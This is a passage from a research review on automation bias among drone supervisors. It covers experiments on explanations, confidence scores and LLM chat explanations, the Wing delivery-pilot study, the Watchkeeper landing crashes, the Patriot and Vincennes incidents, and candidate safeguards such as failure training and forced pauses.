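The full calculation did help when the recommendation was right. The success rate on those missions rose from 88% to 94%, and the average time for a correct decision fell from 18 seconds to 13.5. But to succeed, people had to choose the recommended vehicle and also judge correctly whether the software's information was accurate. The software sometimes made a small error but still recommended the right vehicle, and people who chose that vehicle but overlooked the error did not count as successful. Some of the improvement may therefore come from people spotting more harmless errors rather than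 accepting more good advice.

A later experiment measured only whether participants accepted the software's recommendations. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students completed 100 missions with little explanation and 100 with the full calculation. The software recommended the right vehicle 75% of the time.

| | Little explanation | Full calculation |
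|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 28% | 27% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 |

Sensitivity improved because people accepted more of the correct recommendations, but they caught almost the same share of the wrong ones. Their criterion also fell, which means they became more inclined to agree. A drone supervisor given such an explanation might reject fewer correct sightings of people but still accept about as many stumps mistaken for people.

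Wrong advice accounts for only part of the 27% error rate. The students chose the right vehicle in about 83% of the practice missions without a recommendation, so they would probably have got about 17% of the missions wrong anyway. By this rough estimate, wrong advice added about ten percentage points of error. The true effect may be larger, because the practice missions came first and people improve at the task.

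Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, combined the results of six experiments with this kind of task. On average, seeing the full calculation led people to accept more correct recommendations but did not significantly change how many wrong ones they rejected. It also made them more inclined to agree with the software. All six experiments came from the same research group and most participants were novices, so the results may not apply to trained supervisors or to tasks that involve judging images.

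In two of the six experiments, with 73 and 88 students, participants could also choose whether to see the full calculation. They chose to see it for only 39% and 43% of missions, even though it appeared without delay. In the first experiment, 12 students never chose it. People asked for it more often when a mission looked difficult, which makes sense if they want to save effort. But a false report may not look difficult, and a supervisor who at first glance takes the stump for a person has no obvious reason to ask for the calculation.

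A related experiment, *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested the effects of the extra information and the recommendation separately. The information helped people choose the right vehicle significantly more often only when they also had a recommendation, in which case they chose correctly 91% of the time. So the information mainly helped people use the recommendation. People judged the accuracy of the information slightly better without a recommendation (94% against 93%). This difference is too small to matter much in practice, but its direction fits the idea that people examine a display less closely once they have an answer.

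### What other experiments on transparency found

Results from other groups vary more. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments, about half of them on military tasks. People responded to a machine's proposals in six experiments, supervised it and stepped in when necessary in five, and only watched in six. They found that transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding to workload when people responded to proposals or supervised the machine. There was less sign of a benefit when people only watched.

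In one of the experiments in which people responded to proposals, they accepted more of the right proposals and rejected more of the wrong ones, which conflicts with the pooled result from Western Australia. But Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite an experiment by Adella Bhaskara and others in which more transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. The effect probably depends on the display's design and how easy the errors are to see. The review cannot settle the disagreement because it counts the experiments that found an improvement and does not estimate an average effect.

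Twelve of the 17 experiments used people without relevant expertise, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. An exception was a set of experiments by Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson with licensed nuclear power plant operators. Operators responded faster to faults when the control-room displays showed what the automation was doing next to the equipment it controlled. But they detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked its systems less when separate displays described what the software running the whole plant was doing. A supervisor who reads a drone's account of its actions may similarly spend less time watching its video.

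*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and others, which found that transparency greatly improved the accuracy of people working with automation and also made them depend on it more. Both effects could occur without people catching any more errors, because accepting more of the correct advice is enough to raise accuracy.

### Does a confidence score help?

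In the 2024 experiment, about half of the students also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. They knew these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the software was right exactly that often.

| | "Highly confident" | "Somewhat confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 91% | 87% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 36% | 26% |
| Correct choices overall (calculated) | 88% | 82% |

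The students accepted more advice and decided faster when the labels showed high confidence. Yet on average they did no better than students who never saw a label, because they accepted more of the wrong advice at high confidence as well as more of the right advice.

Students in this group also had little to gain from using the software better. They were right about 82% of the time when they practised without it. If they had followed the software when it was 90% reliable and used their own judgement when it was 60% reliable, they would have been right about 90% and 82% of the time, barely more than the 88% and 82% they achieved. Confidence scores should help more when the person and the machine are good at different cases and the scores show which cases each is good at.

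Earlier results were mixed too. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter gave pilots continually updated information about how confident an aid was in its advice on in-flight icing. These pilots showed less automation bias than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability, but many of them rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was right. In experiments by Megan Bartlett and Jason McCarley, people judged whether an image contained more blue or orange dots. Seeing how certain an aid was did not help them, whether its certainty appeared as a rating, a ratio or a percentage. Pharmer and colleagues also found no benefit from showing confidence estimates in a ship-collision task.

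Confidence scores can also make a drone's mistakes harder to catch. If the detector labels the stump a person with 91% confidence, the false report looks more reliable than most. In the 2024 experiment, high-confidence advice was wrong only 10% of the time, but people were least likely to catch the errors in it.

### Telling supervisors when the system fails

A list of the conditions in which a detector fails could help a supervisor focus on checking the reports most likely to be false. This kind of explanation has had less direct testing than the others. Gegoff and colleagues told every participant that the software could miss or miscalculate hazards, so their experiment cannot show whether this knowledge helped.

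In the ship task, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students beforehand which factors the aid used: the distance between the ships, the efficiency of the route and the rules for avoiding collisions. The aid gave the right direction on 28 of 32 problems that needed a turn. The students followed it more often and steered more safely than participants in an earlier experiment. But the researchers had also changed the aid to take the collision rules into account, so its advice may simply have made more sense. The students also learned which factors the aid used, not when it fails.

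The 2025 *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* found mixed results for explanations of how a whole system works. They helped in some studies where people judged predictions from tables of data, such as whether someone would reoffend. They made no difference in studies where people could check the system's output by reading the source text. The second group seems closer to drone supervision, but the survey still recommends telling people what an image-reading system is likely to miss, because people who tire of searching images may look only at what the AI has marked. A warning that the detector misses people lying under trees would give a supervisor a reason to look at unmarked video too.

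### Directing attention to the evidence

An explanation can also show supervisors where to look. Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues (2024), in *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested this online with 400 people, who did not need drone experience. Each watched ten videos in which a simulated drone got into trouble and asked for help. They then had seven seconds to choose one of six actions, such as flying lower or landing.

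All participants heard a beep. One group also saw the relevant icons highlighted on the screen, such as those for wind speed and altitude. Other groups saw the highlighted icons and heard a spoken message about the strong wind and high altitude.

| | Beep only | Beep and icons | Beep, icons and speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, all 20 scenarios | 48.7% | 51.3% | 57.3% |
| Correct choices, 13 selected scenarios | 48.7% | 56.9% | 67.6% |

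The improvement is larger in the second row because the researchers left out seven scenarios after seeing the results, and they ran their significance tests only on the remaining 13. The beep-only figure is the same to two decimal places in both rows, which is an unlikely coincidence and may be a mistake. Shortening the spoken sentences did not help, and neither did highlighting each icon only when the voice mentioned it.

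The excluded scenarios show how a true message can mislead. In five of them, the drone had a damaged camera or propeller and an obstacle ahead. Many participants decided to land, although another icon showed that landing was impossible there. The message did not mention that icon, and the screen did not highlight it. Gundappa and colleagues say that people noticed the damage but responded wrongly, and that accuracy in such cases could be lower with the extra information than without it.

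All the messages in this experiment were true, so the experiment does not show whether spoken or visual cues help people catch a false report. In the stump example, highlighting the upright outline could draw the supervisor's attention away from the bark. Highlighting the whole frame, or showing it beside an earlier picture of the same spot, would leave more of the evidence against the drone's report in view.

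### Do unmotivated participants explain the bias?

The 2025 survey, in which nine studies found automation bias and four did not, suggested that a large part of the bias came from participants who had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. The count is slightly unreliable, because the list of nine includes one study twice and the survey's more detailed breakdown adds up to ten:

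| Participants and task | Found bias | Found no bias |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers with no stake in the task or knowledge of it | 5 | 0 |
| People with relevant training on an unfamiliar task | 2 | 0 |
| Experts on a task like their own work | 3 | 4 |

All seven studies in the first two rows found bias, compared with three of the seven in the last row, where the evidence was also weaker. If the studies were otherwise alike, a split this uneven would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on very few studies.

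These groups also differ in more than motivation. Experts on familiar tasks know more and can recognise a wrong recommendation more easily. Most of the studies that found bias asked for predictions, which are harder to check than a claim about something in a picture. The studies in the second row might have separated motivation from expertise, but their participants, such as medical students labelling articles by topic, had neither an incentive nor practice at the task. Counting studies as "found" or "did not find" also gives small and large studies equal weight, although a small study can easily miss a moderate bias.

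Paying people for accuracy has had mixed results. The students in the 2024 vehicle experiment could earn a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars, yet they accepted more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations. In the first of the 2025 experiments, mistakes on missions marked "high risk" cost people more of their bonus. They asked for the full calculation on 40% of these missions and 37% of the others, a difference that could be chance, and they were no more accurate. But in an earlier experiment with the same kind of payment, people checked more and rejected more wrong advice when the risk was high. Rewards for accuracy also reduced reliance on AI in the experiments on saying "I don't know".

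The rates of bias found in online studies are probably too high for working supervisors, because online participants are less motivated. Low motivation is unlikely to explain all of the bias, since students with a bonus at stake and some experts on familiar tasks also showed it. A better test would give crowd workers and experienced supervisors the same false reports, with and without a substantial reward for catching them.

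### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn a detector's output into clear prose and answer a supervisor's questions about it. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a more traditional dashboard. The 57 participants, who all knew something about AI, reviewed 20 alerts about possible cyber-attacks on drones. The system's verdict was right for 14 alerts and wrong for six, and the researchers chose the alerts so that participants could not tell from the system's confidence which verdicts were wrong.

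A third of the participants saw only the verdict. Another third had a dashboard that showed how each measurement had affected the verdict and what would have changed it. The rest could get the same information by chatting with a version of Meta's Llama model. Participants answered before and after using their display.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts adopted after first disagreeing (RAIR) | 35% | 50% | 48% |
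| Right first answers kept against a wrong verdict (RSR) | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Agreement with all verdicts | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Correct final answers | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both displays improved accuracy, but the chat group scored barely above the 70% that someone would have got by accepting every verdict. Participants rated the chat slightly more useful than the dashboard, though their ratings of trust and understanding were almost the same for both.

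The agreement and accuracy figures also allow an estimate of how often people accepted right and wrong verdicts, assuming each answer simply accepted or rejected the verdict. People accepted about 76% of right verdicts without an explanation and 93% with either the dashboard or the chat. They accepted about 70% of wrong verdicts both without an explanation and with the dashboard, and 80% with the chat. By this estimate, the dashboard did no harm, and the chat did less harm than its RSR of 11% suggests.

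The two sets of results are hard to reconcile. One possible reason is that RSR cannot be calculated for someone who never initially disagreed with a wrong verdict, and the analysis may have counted such people as zero. Nguyen and colleagues also report only overall tests across the three groups. With 19 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the gap between 29% and 11% could be chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that explanations increased agreement than that chatting is worse than a dashboard.

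These alerts also differ from a false sighting in their evidence, which consisted of measurements of network traffic and flight. Few people can tell from such numbers that a verdict is wrong, so they have to rely on someone or something to interpret them. With a false sighting, a supervisor can compare a sentence such as "a man is standing by the path" with the video.

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether written explanations help people catch errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations increased the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but barely changed how often people overrode wrong advice. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

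The clearest counter-example is *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), in which people answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools.

| Help from the AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
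| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The language model's explanations helped people use its right answers and recover from its wrong ones. This may be because an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the argument, so a careful reader can find the step that fails. Judging from the overall scores, the AI was right only about 60% of the time, so people had good reason to read critically. Even so, when the AI was wrong, people answered incorrectly more than half the time.

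Access to the underlying evidence also seems to help people catch a language model's mistakes. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, while links to sources helped them reject incorrect ones. For a drone's report, the closest thing to a source is the video frame. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites a finding that people notice whether a model's responses are consistent more readily than whether they are correct. A supervisor might therefore catch a report that describes the "person" as standing in one sentence and lying down in the next. But if the report consistently describes the stump as a motionless man in a brown coat, the supervisor can find the mistake only by looking at the frame.

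## What do field studies and accidents show?

The most detailed study of working drone supervisors included no false reports, so it can't show whether supervisors would notice one. Accident investigations describe machines that did misread their surroundings. But in two British drone crashes, the crews had switched off the machine's safety checks, so these were not typical cases of people trusting a machine too much.

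### Delivery pilots at Wing

Pilots at Wing, a drone-delivery company, rarely control individual drones. Wing says they oversee many flights at once across a whole service area, while the system plans routes, checks its own condition and flags problems. The pilot's main decision is whether to pause deliveries, which prevents further takeoffs.

Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, tested whether supervising drones gets harder as the number of drones increases. Oregon State University and Wing collaborated on the study. Seven Wing pilots took part, but the researchers excluded one because the simulator had the wrong settings. The other six had supervised drones for about three years on average. They supervised simulated flights at a Wing training centre, using the company's own control screen.

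Each pilot worked two one-hour sessions. The average number of drones in the air at once was 27 or 31 in the first session, depending on the group, and 76 in the second. Each session included three uneventful ten-minute periods and three with an unexpected event. The events were one crewed aircraft coming near the drones, two crewed aircraft coming near them, and weather turning bad enough that the pilot was supposed to pause deliveries.

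The researchers used wearable sensors to estimate the pilots' workload, which averaged about 29 out of 100 with either fleet, far below their overload threshold of 60. Their computer model had predicted 78 for the smaller fleets and 92 for the larger one. Adams and colleagues say the results "debunk" the theory that pilots perform worse with more drones. That claim is too strong for a study of six people, especially as all of them supervised the larger fleet second, after an hour's practice. It also conflicts with the headset experiment, in which pilots knew less about their drones when they had more of them.

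#### Where the pilots looked

An eye tracker recorded which display each pilot was looking at:

| Display | Share of looking time |
|---|---|
| Map of nearby crewed aircraft | 57% |
| Wing's display of its drones | 19% |
| Weather report | 4% |
| Elsewhere, including off the screens | 20% |

Each pilot looked at the drone display for about 11 minutes of the hour with the smaller fleets and under 10 minutes with the larger one. Divided by the number of drones in the air, that is about 24 seconds per drone with the smaller fleets and 8 with the larger. The comparison is crude, because a pilot can see many drones in one glance at the map. But when two crewed aircraft appeared during the larger-fleet session, none of the six pilots clicked on anything in the drone display for ten minutes, and each looked at it for only about two of those minutes.

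These priorities make sense because a crewed aircraft has people on board and the drones fly themselves. But a pilot who works this way would probably overlook a misreading that the system had not flagged.

#### The missed weather report

The pilots also answered three questions about what was happening and got more than 92% right, but the questions were easy. For two of them, pilots had to say whether they expected to change the system's status or expected its operation to change in the next few minutes, and the right answer was nearly always "no". For the third, they had to name the aircraft that was flying most erratically. When no aircraft was causing trouble, the researchers accepted any aircraft on the map.

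Most of the wrong answers came after the weather changed. No alarm sounded, and the only sign was a new line of coded text in which, for example, the wind speed rose from 12 knots to 22. In the first session, four of the six pilots had apparently not paused deliveries about two minutes after the change, and three still hadn't after more than five and a half minutes. Most did better in the second session, when they knew what to expect.

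This is the closest the study came to testing for omission errors. It may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers replaced Wing's usual weather tools with text on a slide and didn't tell the first two pilots roughly when to expect an update. Still, half of a group of experienced supervisors overlooked a real problem for several minutes when nothing drew their attention to it.

The study can't show how the pilots would have treated a false report, because all of the staged events were real within the simulation and appeared on displays that did not depend on the drones' sensors. Six pilots would also have been too few to measure how often pilots accept false reports. If each had received one false report and caught it, the 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate would still have run from 0% to 46%.

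Adams and colleagues planned a second phase that would vary factors such as the size of the area and the density of drones in it, but they do not appear to have published any results. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes another study led by Adams, in which certified pilots supervised four large simulated firefighting aircraft, commanding each one separately and answering radio calls. The pilots managed the four aircraft, but their performance fell when they had to avoid other traffic, especially when two aircraft approached at once from distant places. Supervising four aircraft that need commands may be harder than supervising 76 that don't. This study also concerned real hazards, not false reports.

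### Two drones that registered a landing in mid-air

The British Army's Watchkeeper surveillance drone lands automatically while a crew monitors it from a ground control station. Two Watchkeepers crashed, in October 2014 and November 2015, after their software registered a landing while they were still in the air.

The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) explains the second crash almost moment by moment. The drone's software used two tests to detect a landing. First, laser altimeters under the fuselage had to show that the ground was less than a metre away. Then the drone's vertical acceleration and the speed at which its nose was dropping had to resemble those of a touchdown. After checking for a bounce, the software registered the drone as on the ground and pushed the nose down so that the front wheel could steer.

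On the day of the crash, fog covered the airfield at Boscombe Down in southern England. As the drone began its approach, its lasers reflected off cloud just beneath it. The drone was also slightly too high, so it dipped its nose to reach the correct path, and the software registered that movement as a touchdown.

| Time before impact | Height | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12 min 40 s | over 90 m | The lasers misread the cloud, and the software aborted the first landing |
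| 7 min 51 s | over 90 m | The lasers misread the cloud again, and the software registered a touchdown and a bounce, then aborted |
| 5 min 8 s | – | The crew selected "master override", which blocks every automatic abort |
| 62 s | 110 m | On the third approach, the lasers read 0.34 m and 0.94 m |
| 58 s | 99 m | The software registered the drone as on the ground |
| 22 s | 41 m | The software rejected both laser readings but did not correct the landing status |
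| 1.5 s | 7 m | The software pushed the nose down |

The drone also measured its height by air pressure and GPS, and either measurement would have exposed the laser error. The software did not compare them with the laser readings at the start of the approach.

#### What the crew could have known

The fog hid the ground from the drone's camera. On all three approaches, the crew's screens showed "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT", which meant that the landing had not progressed within 2.8 seconds of the first low laser reading. The message did not indicate that the software had mistaken cloud for the ground. On the second and third approaches, the screens also briefly showed "Air Jump", the software's term for a bounce. A drone 100 metres up can't bounce, so this message was evidence that something was badly wrong. But it lasted only about two seconds on the last approach, and the crew would have had to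 know what it meant to recognise the problem. Even the investigators had to consult the manufacturer's specification to work out what the software had done.

But the crew did not need to know the exact cause to be suspicious. Two unexplained aborts were a good reason to stop and ask for help, and they had time to do so because the drone had fuel for several more hours. The captain reported feeling under pressure to land, partly because it would soon be dark, but knew that the crew could stay on duty much longer. They did discuss the problem with the officer who had authorised the flight before selecting the override.

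Even after that, they had nearly a minute to save the drone, until its nose dropped. The override does not block a manual abort, and any abort resets the landing status.

#### Was this automation bias?

The inquiry named three causes: the software's use of laser height so early in the approach, the cloud, and the flawed landing logic. It did not name automation bias, and the term probably doesn't fit this crash, because the crew overrode the software, which had twice been right to abandon the landing even though it had misread the drone's height.

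The crash looks more like a cry-wolf effect built into the procedure. Cloud could trigger false warnings that the drone was too close to the ground, so Watchkeeper had a separate override for them. The crew selected it before the first approach, as their checklist required. Without the override, a ground warning, though false, would probably have aborted the landing and interrupted the faulty sequence that led to the crash.

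The crew may still have trusted the drone too much in another way, since they relied on it to land in fog without its safeguards. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) quotes Air Marshal Dick Garwood, who headed the Defence Safety Authority and wrote that the manufacturer's documents wrongly described Watchkeeper as an all-weather aircraft. He wrote that this had probably given operators "expectations beyond its true capabilities". This official judgement about over-trust concerns what operators had read about the drone, not how this crew treated its messages.

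The crew in the first crash had also distrusted part of the drone. According to the official report, quoted by FlightGlobal, they worried that the laser altimeters would perform badly over a wet runway. They knew a height discrepancy would abort the landing, so they selected overrides, including the master override. In turbulence, the software then registered a touchdown while the drone was still in the last 20 metres of its descent. If this drone was descending as fast as the second one, the crew had at most about 12 seconds to notice and react.

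The crew's doubts about the lasers were reasonable, but the master override also removed protection against unrelated errors. According to IBTimes UK's *Oops! Multi-million pound UK Army surveillance drone crashed due to computer glitch*, the inquiry concluded that the crew had not caused the accident. The inquiry also found that the manufacturer had given too little information about the override and that the crew had poor awareness of the weather.

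A general's report on a third Watchkeeper crash, in March 2017, quoted by Janes, found that the defence ministry and the manufacturer had "an incomplete level of detailed technical understanding" of the drone. Crews are unlikely to have understood it better than they did.

### The Patriot and the Vincennes

The Watchkeeper software misread the drone's height. In a false "person detected", the machine instead misidentifies something it has observed. Two military accidents that did not involve drones are closer to this second kind of error. CSET compares them in its paper on automation bias, which draws on official reviews and later research.

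The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS are air-defence systems that track aircraft and missiles by radar, can classify them as friendly or hostile, and can fire with or without a person's approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot systems twice misclassified coalition aircraft as threats, and three people died. In some of the Patriot incidents that year, the system was set to require a person's approval before firing, and an operator gave it.

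In an official review in 2005, the Defense Science Board blamed a series of human and machine failures and criticised the way the Army operated the system, its procedures, its displays and its software. CSET's statement that the operators "exhibited automation bias" comes from a later researcher. This interpretation is plausible because Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, training relied on rote drills, and the system had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. But CSET doesn't describe what evidence against the classification the operators could see. If they could see none, their error would not count as automation bias under the stricter definition, even though they confirmed a wrong report.

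Time may also have mattered. The Army's guidance warned that when the target was a ballistic missile, operators would have very little time to decide. An operator trained for that situation might approve a target too quickly even when there was time to check.

In 1988, the USS Vincennes, a US Navy ship with the AEGIS combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to CSET, AEGIS had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship the year before.

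The crew acted as if AEGIS were wrong when it was right, but CSET says only that they did not seem to recognise the information. This may not have been algorithm aversion, since people have to take in advice before they can reject it. The crew may have expected an attack and misread the display, as some students in the life-support experiments apparently misread the nitrogen flow. In that case, telling them to trust AEGIS more would not have helped much.

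CSET uses the two cases to argue that organisations can shape automation bias. Although the systems were similar, the Army tended to favour the machine's decisions and the Navy people's. The comparison illustrates the idea but can't prove it, because there are very few accidents and they happened 15 years apart in different conflicts. Some of the evidence about the Navy's approach also comes from a training manual published in 1991, three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, so the manual may reflect lessons from the accident rather than the attitudes that led to it.

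### Why accidents cannot give a rate

Accident records can't show how many false reports supervisors received, because a supervisor who catches an error usually prevents the accident, and nobody investigates.

Suppose that two organisations each receive 1,000 false reports in a year:

| | Organisation A | Organisation B |
|---|---|---|
| False reports accepted | 50 | 800 |
| Accepted reports that lead to a crash | 1 in 25 | 1 in 400 |
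| Crashes | 2 | 2 |
| Acceptance rate | 5% | 80% |

With these invented figures, the two organisations' accident records would look the same. Organisation B's supervisors accept 16 times as many false reports, but those reports happen to be much less dangerous.

The second Watchkeeper crash shows how errors can go unrecorded. The lasers misread the cloud on all three approaches, but the first two errors did no damage. If the cloud had cleared before the third approach, the drone would probably have landed safely, and no inquiry would have revealed the earlier errors. Because the automatic safeguards stopped the first two landings, these near misses don't show how often crews catch a misreading themselves.

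Accident records also over-represent errors that destroy something. A crash into a runway leaves wreckage and a detailed flight log, but a drone that tracks a tree stump it has labelled a person may only return late. If the missing person dies elsewhere in the search area, nobody may ever connect the death to the false report.

Investigators can usually establish what the machine did more easily than what people believed. For example, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Pitot system blockage results in unmanned aircraft accident* describes a ScanEagle survey drone that crashed in 2019 after a blockage in its airspeed measurement system. Afterwards, the operator gave its pilots refresher training on incorrect readings, and the manufacturer planned a software update that would trigger an alarm for false readings on the ground. These changes should make such errors easier to notice, but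 they don't show that the crew had trusted the machine too much.

Records of ordinary work are more useful than accidents for estimating how often people accept a system's reports, because they include the reports that people rejected. The flagged images from the search for Patricia Wu-Murad and the study of real air traffic alerts are both examples, but neither gives an acceptance rate for drone supervisors. The people who checked the search images were looking for the detector's mistakes, while a supervisor with several drones in the air has other work to do. To calculate the rate, an organisation would have to keep every report its drones sent, along with the video and the supervisor's response, and later have someone who had not seen the response check a random sample of the reports against the video.

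## Which safeguards work, and what do the rules require?

Letting supervisors practise with a machine that fails has reduced automation bias in experiments, but nobody appears to have tried it with false drone reports. The same is true of most other remedies. The main European rule on automation bias does not apply yet, and it will exclude many drones when it does.

| Remedy | Where researchers tested it | Tested on false drone reports? |
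|---|---|---|
| Practice with failures | Simulated life-support system | No, borrowed |
| Judging before seeing the machine's answer | Various decisions with AI advice | No, borrowed |
| Enforced pause | Decisions with AI advice | No, borrowed |
| Explicit alerts | Simulated robots on a map | No, all alerts were true |
| Second reviewer | Target identification from a simulated drone | Nearly, with wrong AI labels |
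| Testing human responses before flight | Simulated drones | No, tested pilots' commands |

### Practice with failures

In the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who had already seen the aid fail were much less likely to accept a later wrong diagnosis. An earlier experiment with a similar simulator suggests that trainees need to see the particular kind of failure they will face. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) warned 23 engineering students that the aid could fail. During training, the aid missed two of ten faults for about half of the students and worked perfectly for the rest. In the test afterward, it missed two more faults and then gave a wrong diagnosis.

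| | Warned only | Warned and trained with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Did not notice the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Did not notice the second | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The students who had practised with faults the aid missed watched more closely while it was silent, but they were no better at catching its wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which wrong diagnoses during training made students check diagnoses more carefully but not watch more closely between alarms. Drone supervisors would therefore probably need to practise with both false reports and missed people.

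The warning alone did little, since most students who received only that overlooked the first fault the system missed. After experiencing one real miss, they did almost as well as the others, presumably because the fault eventually showed in the readings. An operator gets no such sign when a drone flies past a missing person, so a trainer would have to reveal the miss.

Between alarms, students who had practised with missed faults opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for the others. A drone supervisor would have to take the time for this extra checking from other work. Practice with false reports could also make supervisors too suspicious, so the training should include plenty of true ones.

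According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Dietrich Manzey co-wrote that review, but two years later he and his colleagues suggested that experiencing failures may be an effective countermeasure. Both can be true if training reduces the bias without eliminating it. In both of their experiments, students encountered the later failure on the same day as the first, so we don't know whether the benefit lasts for months.

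### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

One safeguard is to make people give their own answer first, so that they can't simply adopt the machine's. Researchers call measures like this cognitive forcing. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that they reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make a single decision. But in a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three such measures failed, particularly among participants who were less inclined to think hard about problems.

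*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites a finding that the measures that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. If a safeguard asks supervisors to type an answer to a question, those who find it frustrating may type anything to get past it.

An alert could show the supervisor the video frame without the drone's label, and reveal the label only after the supervisor has entered what they see. The supervisor would still know where to look. If each answer took ten seconds, a supervisor of four drones that each send eight reports an hour would spend just over five minutes of every hour answering.

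The greater danger is that supervisors will stick to a wrong first answer, as people usually did in the data Berger and colleagues pooled. A supervisor who has just typed "bush" may therefore dismiss the drone's correct report of a person. Sending the drone closer whenever it and the supervisor disagree would take some flying time but make that mistake less likely.

### Enforced pauses and checks

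A forced delay gives people time to look at the evidence, but they may still ignore it. In an experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants whose trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds after seeing its recommendation before they could decide. This reduced over-reliance and improved their accuracy. Participants whose trust was below 5 instead saw an "AI is thinking" message for ten seconds before the recommendation, but this did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

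Pausing only when a supervisor's trust is high limits the delay, but trust ratings did not predict how much Army aviators used automation. A drone system could instead pause in response to behaviour, such as when a supervisor has accepted several reports within a second or two each. If the drone needs approval to act, the pause will also delay its response to real people.

Requiring supervisors to open the video would help those who skip it, but not those who look without taking in what they see, as some of the life-support students apparently did. Asking supervisors an open question about what the video shows would probably be better, because they can't answer properly without looking.

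### Explicit alerts

In *Show Me What's Wrong*, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) tested whether warnings help people supervise several robots. They analysed data from 21 people, mostly students, who watched three or six simulated robots follow routes on a map. Every five seconds a robot began to drift off its route. Six seconds later it either corrected itself or stopped, unless the participant had already steered it back. In half of the trials, a warning icon appeared in a list beside the map when a robot drifted.

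With six robots, the warnings shortened the average reaction to a drift by 2.1 seconds and prevented about 1.5 stops per two-and-a-half-minute trial. With three robots, the warnings shortened reactions by about one second, but the number of stops did not differ significantly.

The warnings also drew attention away from the map. More than half of the participants said that when they had warnings, they used the map mainly to steer robots back. One participant lost track of the other robots while dealing with a series of warnings. This did no harm in the experiment, because every drift produced a warning and every warning was correct.

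A drone that misreads its surroundings triggers no warning, so a supervisor who has learned to wait for warnings may be less likely to notice the error. Bahodi and colleagues recommend designs that encourage people to keep an overview, and some of their participants suggested putting the warnings on the map.

### A second sensor or reviewer

A second sensor can expose a false report if it makes different mistakes from the first. Take the moorland example, in which a detector sends 585 reports from 10,000 scenes and only 90 of them are true. Suppose a thermal camera confirms 90% of the true reports:

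| False reports that the thermal camera also confirms | True reports left | False reports left | Chance that a remaining report is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81 | about 50 | 62% |
| 50% | 81 | about 248 | 25% |

The second row might describe a hot afternoon, when rocks that look like people are also as warm as people. In both cases, the camera fails to confirm nine real people. The system could avoid losing them by moving unconfirmed reports down the list instead of deleting them.

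Extra sensors help only if the software compares them, which Watchkeeper's did not do early in the approach.

A second person should help more if they haven't seen the drone's message, since the simulated teams of Baker and colleagues gained nothing on wrongly labelled objects when every member had seen the same label. But if both people must agree before anyone acts, they will also reject more true reports. Two reviewers who each accept 90% of true reports would jointly accept only 81% if their mistakes were independent.

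### Testing human responses before flight

Developers can also look for dangerous combinations of human and drone behaviour before a mission. *HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser, Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2024) adapts fuzz testing for this purpose. In fuzz testing, engineers feed a program many varied inputs to find ones it handles badly. The team tested their own system for flying several drones.

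The team started with about 160,000 possible combinations of settings and pilot actions and ran 700 tests in simulation, with software in place of the pilot. Two team members then repeated 29 of the tests with a real handheld controller. After some disagreement, four researchers judged 19 of the 29 to be problematic. The team had deliberately picked tests that looked abnormal or interesting, so this is not a failure rate.

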